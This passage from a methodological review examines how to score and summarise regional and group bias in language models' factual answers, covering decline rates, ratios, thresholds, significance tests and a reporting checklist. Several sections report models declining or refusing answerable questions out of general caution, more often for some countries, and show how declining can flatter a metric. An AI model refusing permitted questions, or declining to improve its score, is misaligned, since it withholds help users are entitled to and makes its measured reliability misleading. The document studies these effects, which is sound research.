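Scoring answers only as right or wrong counts "I don't know" as wrong, although it is much less likely to mislead anyone than a false answer. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has three grades instead. An answer is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is wrong if it contradicts the reference, even tentatively. Otherwise it counts as declined. For example, when asked which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, a model that answers "Wout Weghorst" is correct. If it tentatively adds that van Dijk scored too, the answer is wrong. If it only tells the user to look it up, the answer counts as declined.

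Models from 2024 differed greatly in how often they declined to answer. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, got 60.8% wrong and declined 1.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, got 36.1% wrong and declined 35.0%. GPT-4o gave more correct answers, but Claude was right on a larger share of the questions it answered (44.5% against about 39%).

Wei and colleagues combined the two measures in an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share correct among all questions and the share correct among attempted ones. This simplifies to:

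F = 2 × correct answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

Each extra guess adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator, so guessing raises the score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For example, a model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and suggest subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer instead.

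In SimpleQA Verified, the 2025 revision, Haas and colleagues kept the three grades but clarified the rules for hedging. To find the unclear cases, they had the judge grade each answer ten times, then read the answers whose grades varied most. Under the new rules, a model that lists several possible answers gets credit only if it settles on the right one, and if it settles on none, it counts as declining. Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% of the benchmark's questions correctly, compared with 50.9% for GPT-5, but it declined 64.5% of them. When it answered, it was right about as often as GPT-5 (54.1% and 53.8%).

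*AA-Omniscience*, which Artificial Analysis still updates, penalizes wrong answers. In the original version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and a declined or partially correct answer earns 0. A model's index is its average score multiplied by 100. The prompt also tells models that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer. In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% and GPT-5 on about 49%, so their indices were roughly 0 and −10. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would also have scored 0, ahead of all but three of the 36 models.

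### Whether models decline more about some groups

Some models refuse more often for some countries than for others, but there is little evidence about factual questions. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026) found that the countries for which Llama 3 8B most often answered that it had no data were mainly in Sub-Saharan Africa, followed by Latin America and the Caribbean. Part of this result may reflect how many countries those regions contain, and "no data" may sometimes have been the right answer. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) asked models which emotions people of different nationalities would feel. Llama 3.2, which is small and old like Llama 3 8B, refused much more often for countries such as North Korea and Saudi Arabia, while GPT-4o mini never refused.

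Current models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them decline. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never declined, the Claude models declined 36–49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra declined 63% of the time. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised these rates by only about 5 percentage points on average, so declining seems to depend more on a model's general caution than on whether a correct answer is available. Because the rates differ so much, two models with the same factual knowledge could show quite different regional gaps, depending on how a study counts declined answers.

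### Three ratios from the same 200 answers

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions about each of two regions:

| | Region A | Region B | Ratio (B to A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 60 | |
| Wrong | 12 | 15 | |
| Declined | 8 | 25 | |
| Wrong or declined, out of all questions | 20% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Wrong, out of attempted questions | 12/92 = 13.0% | 15/75 = 20.0% | 1.5 |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 12% | 15% | 1.25 |

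All three ratios are correct, but they measure different things. The ratio of 2.0 is how much more often someone who asks about region B fails to get a correct answer. The ratio of 1.5 is how much less reliable the model's answers about region B are when it gives one, which matters to a user deciding whether to trust an answer. The ratio of 1.25 compares how often a question leads to false information, so it would suit a study of misinformation. It is also the easiest to misread, because a model can improve it by declining more questions.

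If the model had declined five of the questions about region B that it got wrong, it would have 60 correct answers, 10 wrong and 30 declined. The first ratio would still be 2.0, but the second would fall to 1.1 and the third to 0.83. By the third ratio, region B would seem better served than region A, although the model would still answer 20 fewer questions correctly about region B.

### Checking the scores

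Whatever scoring rule they use, researchers should have people re-mark a sample of answers from every group. The reviewers need to know the relevant names and languages, and they shouldn't see the judge's verdicts first. The samples need to be larger than those in most of the studies above. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a judge rejects 5% of the correct answers for one group and 15% for another, a study needs about 140 correct answers from each group. If a pilot shows that the judge almost never accepts a wrong answer, the reviewers can save time by re-marking only the rejected answers. In the study by Sok and colleagues, 99% of the answers the judge accepted were correct, but the judge that Yeom and colleagues tested on multiple-choice questions accepted wrong answers too often for reviewers to skip the accepted ones.

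Researchers should also publish the numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers for each group, and say how they counted partial and vague ones. A reader can calculate all three ratios from the counts (80, 12 and 8 for region A, and 60, 15 and 25 for region B) but can't recover the counts from a ratio such as 1.5.

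## Turning scores into one figure, and comparing figures

Most people who hear about a study never see its counts of correct, wrong and declined answers. They see a headline figure, and the same counts can produce several. In the 200-answer example, the model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly for region A and 60 of 100 for region B. A press release could truthfully report any of the following:

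- The model's accuracy is 20 percentage points higher for region A.
- Its accuracy is 33% higher for region A (80/60 = 1.33).
- Its accuracy is 25% lower for region B (60/80 = 0.75).
- It fails to give a correct answer twice as often for region B (40/20 = 2).

A difference in percentage points doesn't show how accurate a model is, since 99% against 79% is the same gap as 21% against 1%. A ratio doesn't show this either. A model that scores 2% for one region and 1% for another is useless for both, even though it is "twice as accurate" for the first.

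The choice of summary can also affect whether a model appears to have improved. Suppose a new version scores 96% for region A and 90% for region B. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 6, but the ratio of failure rates has risen from 2.0 to 2.5.

### What "29.5% higher accuracy" means

Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) reported in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* that fact-checking accuracy was on average 29.5% higher for the Global North than for the Global South. It is unclear from the text whether this means 29.5 percentage points or a relative increase of 29.5%.

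They gave three models 600 statements from the news, 100 from each of six regions. Half the statements were true and half were false, and the models had to label each one "true", "false" or "unclear". The models saw the statement alone, could look things up in Wikipedia, or received the relevant news article. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracies:

| Set-up | Model | North | South | Difference (points) | Relative increase |
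|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement alone | GPT-4o | 74.7% | 55.3% | 19.4 | 35% |
| Statement alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% | 77.7% | 14.3 | 18% |
| Statement alone | Llama 3.3 | 89.0% | 75.3% | 13.7 | 18% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-4o | 42.3% | 23.3% | 19.0 | 82% |
| Wikipedia | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.0% | 34.0% | 29.0 | 85% |
| Wikipedia | Llama 3.3 | 88.3% | 72.0% | 16.3 | 23% |
| Article supplied | GPT-4o | 99.7% | 97.7% | 2.0 | 2% |
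| Article supplied | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 98.3% | 0.7 | 1% |
| Article supplied | Llama 3.3 | 99.7% | 98.3% | 1.4 | 1% |
| Average | | 83.1% | 70.2% | 12.9 | 29.5% |

The 29.5 figure is the average of the nine relative increases. It can't be the average difference in points, because the largest difference in the table is 29.0 points. The average difference is 12.9 points, less than half of the 29.5 points a reader might assume.

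Averaging relative increases also gives the most weight to the cases where accuracy was lowest. GPT-4o and Claude with Wikipedia account for nearly two thirds of the 29.5%. Dividing the average accuracy for the North by that for the South gives an increase of only 18%.

The accuracies in those two cases were low mainly because the models often answered "unclear", which counted as wrong. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o gave that answer to 396 of the 600 statements and mislabelled only 7. It labelled 57 more statements correctly for the North than for the South, so at least 50 of those 57 must come from a difference in how often it answered "unclear". For Claude, the same calculation gives at least 63 of 87. The headline figure is therefore largely due to the models answering "unclear" more often for statements from the South, rather than mislabelling them.

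Only the statement-alone results measure factual recall, and their average difference is 15.8 points, a relative increase of 24%. The grouping of regions matters less. Coelho and colleagues counted Asia-Pacific in the North, while acknowledging that it contains countries from both North and South. Moving it to the South would lower the 29.5% to about 26% and the 12.9 points to about 12.

### How many topics are skewed

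Another common summary is the share of topics that show a bias. Suppose the 200 questions cover ten topics, with ten questions per region in each. The model gets 8 right for region A in every topic. For region B it gets 3, 4, 4, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8, which add up to 60.

The share of skewed topics depends on how large a gap has to be before it counts. The last column shows what chance alone would produce, on average, if the model had a 70% probability of answering any question correctly, whichever the region:

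| A topic counts as skewed if | Share in the example | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| There is any gap | 80% | 81% |
| The gap is 20 points or more | 50% | 46% |
| The gap is more than 20 points | 30% | 22% |
| It passes Fisher's exact test at 5% | 0% | 1% |

Changing "20 points or more" to "more than 20 points" removes two topics, because two gaps are exactly 20 points. With ten questions per region, every gap is a multiple of ten points, so gaps often equal a round threshold exactly.

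Even the largest gap, 8 against 3, fails Fisher's exact test, a significance test suited to small samples, with a p-value of 0.07. The gap would pass only if Region B scored 2 or less. The 0% therefore mostly reflects how few questions each topic has. With 100 questions per region in each topic and the same accuracies, half the topics would pass.

These shares are all close to what chance would produce, but there is good evidence that the model does worse on region B. The pooled gap is 20 points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 32. The model also does better on region A in all eight topics that have a gap. If the direction were random, all eight would agree less than 1% of the time (2/256). A share of skewed topics doesn't show this agreement unless gaps in each direction are counted separately.

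The interval comes from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions:

- standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.063
- interval = 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.063 = 0.08 to 0.32

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. This formula treats every question as independent. Treating the ten topics as the sample instead gives nearly the same interval here (7 to 33 points), but the interval could be much wider if the topics differed more.

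Testing every topic separately can also produce false alarms. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. For 21 countries, each compared with the United States, the chance would be about 66% if the tests were independent, but they aren't fully independent because they share the American score. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This makes real gaps harder to detect, so it is better to choose a few important comparisons in advance.

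Thresholds cause similar trouble when researchers apply them to individual answers. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, had a model judge rate answers from 0 to 1, with low ratings for biased ones, and counted every answer below 0.6 as biased. They preferred this to an average because an average can hide extremes. In their example, two models both average 0.5, but one gets 0 for half its answers and 1 for the rest, while the other always gets 0.5. They want the erratic model to look worse, but a threshold of 0.6 counts half of its answers as biased and all of the steady model's. A threshold of 0.4 would count none of the steady model's answers as biased.

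### The largest gap between any two groups

When there are many groups, researchers often subtract the lowest score from the highest. Moayeri and colleagues did this for regions and income groups. The resulting gap doesn't depend on the scores in between, so seven regions that score 80, 79, 79, 79, 79, 79 and 50 have the same 30-point gap as seven that score 80, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 and 50.

This gap also tends to grow with the number of groups, even if the model knows them all equally well. Suppose that each group's score has a standard error of 3 points, which is what about 230 questions give at an accuracy of 70%. Some groups will be lucky and others unlucky, and with more groups the extremes lie further apart. The average gap from chance alone would be:

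| Number of groups | Average gap between highest and lowest (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 |
| 22 | 11 |

An 11-point gap in a study of 22 countries may therefore reflect no real difference between them. The 40-point gap that Almeida and colleagues found is far too large for chance to explain, even though some of their countries had standard errors much larger than 3 points.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that the problem affects all the common summaries of differences between groups, including ratios and variances. In the paper's simulations, splitting 5,000 people equally into more groups made every summary overstate the true differences by more. So a model could appear more biased by language than by age only because there are more languages than age groups.

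For the variance, they give an exact correction:

true variance = measured variance − average squared standard error

If seven regions have scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each score has a standard error of 3, the estimated true variance is 25 − 9 = 16, so the estimated true standard deviation is 4. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the variance is counted as zero.

The bootstrap, a popular way to calculate intervals, can add to the error. It repeatedly draws new samples from the observed answers and recalculates the summary for each, which adds a second layer of chance variation to the one already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, all with a true accuracy of 80%, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 repetitions, the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never included zero, even when the researchers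 applied the correction above to each new sample. When they corrected for both layers, the intervals included zero 99.7% of the time.

The same problem appeared in real data. A model that predicted which Americans earned over $50,000 seemed to identify high earners less reliably in some racial and age groups than in others. After the full correction, the data no longer ruled out equal performance.

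Randomly regrouping the countries is a simpler check, and it accounts for the number of groups. If researchers shuffle the region labels a few thousand times and 2% of the shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.02.

The ten regroupings that Moayeri and colleagues used give a rough idea of the typical chance gap, but even an observed gap larger than all ten would have a p-value of about 0.09 (1/11).

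### Correlation with national income

A correlation uses every country's score and doesn't require dividing countries into groups, but it doesn't measure the size of the gap. If accuracy rose with each step up in income, but only from 70.1% in the poorest country to 70.5% in the richest, the rank correlation between accuracy and income would still be 1, the highest possible value.

Almeida and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between accuracy and gross domestic product, but this figure is quite uncertain because it covers only 22 countries. Its 95% interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.9. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation with the logarithm of gross domestic product was 0.56 for the same answers, so the choice of formula changed the result considerably.

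Whether a study averages before or after correlating also affects the result. Almeida and colleagues averaged each country's accuracy over nine models before correlating it with income, which removes much of the noise. Moayeri and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for every combination of model and statistic and then averaged the correlations. Each of these correlations relies on one answer per country, and noisy data pulls correlations towards zero. Their strongest result, −0.40 between error and output per worker, might therefore have been much stronger if they had averaged the errors first. We therefore can't compare the two studies' correlations to determine which kind of fact is more closely tied to wealth.

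### Whether every question counts equally

An average over several countries can give equal weight to every question, every country or every inhabitant. The English questions that Almeida and colleagues wrote include 811 about Australia, 849 about New Zealand and 59 about Papua New Guinea. Suppose that a model answers 70% correctly for the first two countries and 40% for Papua New Guinea. Its score for Oceania would be:

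- 69% if every question counts equally
- 60% if every country counts equally
- about 63% if countries count by population

Pooling all the questions gives Papua New Guinea almost no weight in the overall figure. Weighting countries equally suits a study of whether a model treats countries alike, while weighting them by population suits a study of how well the model serves people.

However, equal weighting roughly doubles the standard error, from about 1.1 to 2.3 points, because one third of the score now depends on 59 questions. Leaving out small groups would avoid this, but Lum and colleagues object that it excludes people who are often already marginalised. It is better to keep the small groups and either report the wider interval or write more questions.

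### The published figures side by side

The table lists headline figures from earlier sections with the choices behind them.

| Figure | What is counted | Denominator | Standard of no bias | Fact set | Scoring | Model generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrabi and colleagues: 3.4% and 38.6% | Polarised statements | Statements with a target word | Every statement is neutral | ConceptNet and GenericsKB | Regard classifier | None (describes knowledge bases) |
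| Moayeri and colleagues: 1.5 times | Average error, Sub-Saharan Africa relative to North America | Questions with a usable answer | Equal error for every region | Eleven national statistics | Relative size of the error | 2023 |
| Almeida and colleagues: 12 of 22 | Countries at least 20 points behind the United States | Countries | The same accuracy as for the United States | Events from 2015 to 2025 | Model judge | 2024–2025 |
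| Coelho and colleagues: 29.5% | Relative increase in accuracy, North over South | Nine combinations of model and set-up | Equal accuracy | True and false news statements | Matching label; "unclear" is wrong | 2024 |
| Rhue and colleagues: 8.3 points | Difference in miss rate, actresses minus actors | Oscar winners, five runs each | Equal miss rate | Oscar winners | Matching surname | GPT-3.5 |
| Ko and colleagues: 0.574 | Average difference between "she" and "he" in how often an occupation is chosen | 40 occupations | Balance | Ambiguous sentences | Most probable option | GPT-4o mini, 2024 |
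| Munis and colleagues: 31% | Topics with a bias score above 0.5 | Topics | No answers from the language's home country in the top ten | Facts in 16 topics | Ranking by probability | Small models, up to 2025 |
| Li and colleagues: 21.6% | Relative increase in naming the controlling country when asked in its language | Disputed territories with one country in control | The same answer in every language | Territorial disputes | Matching country | GPT-4, 2023 |
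| Cao and colleagues: 30.4% and 16.5% | Correct answers | Facts, averaged over 41 relations | Accuracy doesn't depend on how common the answers are | LAMA and WIKI-UNI | Top-ranked word | BERT, 2018 |

Figures from the same study are the easiest to compare. The two from Mehrabi and colleagues use the same target words and classifier, so they show that GenericsKB has the larger polarised share. Rhue and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the Oscars are comparable for the same reason. The two accuracies from Cao and colleagues come from one model and one scoring method, but the test sets contain different facts. For each relation in WIKI-UNI, they cut answers that appeared more often than the median down to the median count and removed answers that appeared less often, so the rarest answers are missing.

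No two figures from different studies can be compared as published. The two closest studies are probably those by Almeida and colleagues and by Coelho and colleagues, since both tested GPT-4o and scored its answers as right or wrong. In Coelho and colleagues' fact-checking study, GPT-4o scored 75% for North America and 43% for Africa when given only the statement, a gap of 32 percentage points. To calculate a comparable gap from Almeida and colleagues' benchmark, we would need GPT-4o's correct, wrong and declined answers for each country, limited to events before its training cutoff. We would also have to agree on which region Mexico belongs to. Even then, the two gaps would not be fully comparable, because a model that guesses will be right half the time about whether a statement is true, but hardly ever right on an open question about an event.

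Comparing the results of Moayeri and colleagues with those of Almeida and colleagues would require running both benchmarks on the same models, counting a statistic as correct if it falls within a set margin of the true value (say 5%), and calculating the gaps for the same 22 countries. This would show whether national statistics or news events produce the larger gap.

Other figures can't be converted at all. The sentences that Ko and colleagues used have no correct answer, so the 0.574 can't be turned into a difference in accuracy, even with more data. To compare a current model with the 38.6% for GenericsKB, researchers would have to have the model write statements about the same target words, then label them with the same classifier. That would compare the model's writing with a knowledge base, but it still wouldn't test the model's factual recall.

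*Lost in Translation* (2026) applies measurement invariance, a principle from psychology, to bias tests in different languages. Under this principle, scores from two versions of a test are comparable only if both versions measure the same thing. The paper recommends first measuring how much the score changes when the procedure is repeated in the same language. A difference between the Italian and Turkish scores means little if it is no larger than that change.

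### Whether different bias measures agree

If several tests all measure gender bias, they should broadly agree on which models are most biased. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard criteria. Scores from tests of the same trait should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores from tests of other traits (discriminant validity).

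In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests, all adapted to gender and occupations, on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one test the model had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, and in another it invented a person with a given job. Eight tests found bias, while on the other two nearly every model gave neutral answers.

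The eight tests didn't agree on how to rank the models. Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common, was 0.07, below the average of 0.12 expected from random rankings. With so few models, the study could have missed weak agreement, but strong agreement is very unlikely.

Even the direction of the bias depended on the test. The models mostly favoured women when they had to choose a candidate, but tended to follow the usual stereotypes when they invented people or decided whom a pronoun referred to. A company could therefore choose a test that makes its model look biased towards men or towards women. The candidate choices were still more lopsided for social class, where the models picked the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 decisions.

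Guey and colleagues think the tests rank models differently because they measure different things. They added six weaker models to check whether the original ones were too similar to rank. This made several tests more internally consistent but didn't bring their rankings into agreement. Noise may still be part of the explanation, because some tests remained unreliable. Reliability here means how closely the rankings from two halves of a test's questions match, adjusted for the test's length. With the weaker models included, it was 0.71 for one test and 0.22 for another, so we would expect a correlation of only about 0.4 between them even if both measured the same thing. The opposite directions are better evidence for their view, because noise alone would be unlikely to split the tests so neatly by format.

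The tests were also short, with 12 to 40 questions each. Guey and colleagues estimate that one test would need about 250 questions instead of 40 to reliably rank models this similar, and another would need about 1,000 instead of 32. They rebuilt all ten tests themselves, so the original versions might behave somewhat differently.

Berrayana and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with three methods and five models. They used the same nationalities throughout, so that differences in the groups couldn't explain the results. Llama 3.1 8B came last on multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, second when a model judge rated its answers, and third when a program compared the sentiment of its answers about different nationalities. It lost marks on the multiple-choice test for replying that a question wasn't answerable, even when that was arguably reasonable. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B,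 was also one of the five models, so it rated its own answers as well as those of Llama 3.1 8B.

Bias measures sometimes agree. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) reports that its new measure correlated positively with several others, although it also reports a correlation of −0.6 between two established measures.

All of this evidence concerns stereotypes and the treatment of groups. No one seems to have run several tests of regional factual recall on the same models to see whether the tests rank the models alike. These tests might well agree more with each other than tests of stereotypes do, because a correct answer is easier to define than an unbiased one, but benchmarks already differ in how they rank regions.

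### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A benchmark has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about what it is meant to measure, such as mathematical reasoning or regional bias. In a review involving 29 experts, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the builders of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences had established construct validity.

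About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested or covered something with no settled meaning. (A later passage gives 47.8% as a share of all the benchmarks, but the first description implies that share is about 37%.) Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar things.

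Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers of the other papers have no direct way to tell whether a difference between models is real or due to chance.

The review covers benchmarks of all kinds, so it doesn't show how bias benchmarks would score. It also stops at 2024, and when two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. But its advice applies directly to measuring bias in factual knowledge. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a broad concept separately, testing whether the answer format affects the results, and checking what kinds of mistakes cause a low score. For example, a regional gap that consists mostly of missing numbers or misspelled names isn't good evidence of a gap in knowledge.

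### When one figure is enough

A single figure is useful for tracking successive versions of a model on one fixed test. If a developer asks each version the same questions and scores the answers in the same way, many of the test's flaws affect every version alike and largely cancel out in the comparison. For example, if a judge wrongly rejects 15% of the correct answers about region B, a rise in true accuracy from 60% to 80% appears as a rise from 51% to 68%. Both scores are too low, but the improvement is still clear.

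Single figures also make it more practical to compare models. Lum and colleagues point out that a developer may be choosing among hundreds of candidate models and could not compare hundreds of bar charts with 40 groups in each. Berrayana and colleagues argue that a company needs to know how a model compares with the alternatives more than it needs the model's absolute score.

However, scores from different years can be compared only if the test stays the same. Almeida and colleagues designed their benchmark so that recent events can be added each year, which keeps it current but makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. A fixed test, though, becomes less useful over time. Its questions may end up in the training text, so Bean and colleagues advise keeping some of them private. And once models answer nearly everything correctly, or always give the neutral answer, their scores are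 too similar to show differences between them.

### A checklist for reporting

A study that reports a bias in factual knowledge should state:

- the numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers for each model, group and topic
- whether the headline figure is a difference in points or a relative change, and what its denominator is
- the standard of no bias, and why it suits the questions
- how the researchers chose the facts and assigned them to groups
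- whether questions, countries or people count equally in the averages
- a 95% interval for every gap, and how many comparisons the researchers made
- the gap that random regrouping produces, if the figure is the largest gap among several groups
- any threshold, when the researchers chose it, and the results for slightly higher and lower ones
- how often people agreed with the scoring, separately for each group
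- the exact model version, the date, the wording of the prompts, and whether the model could search
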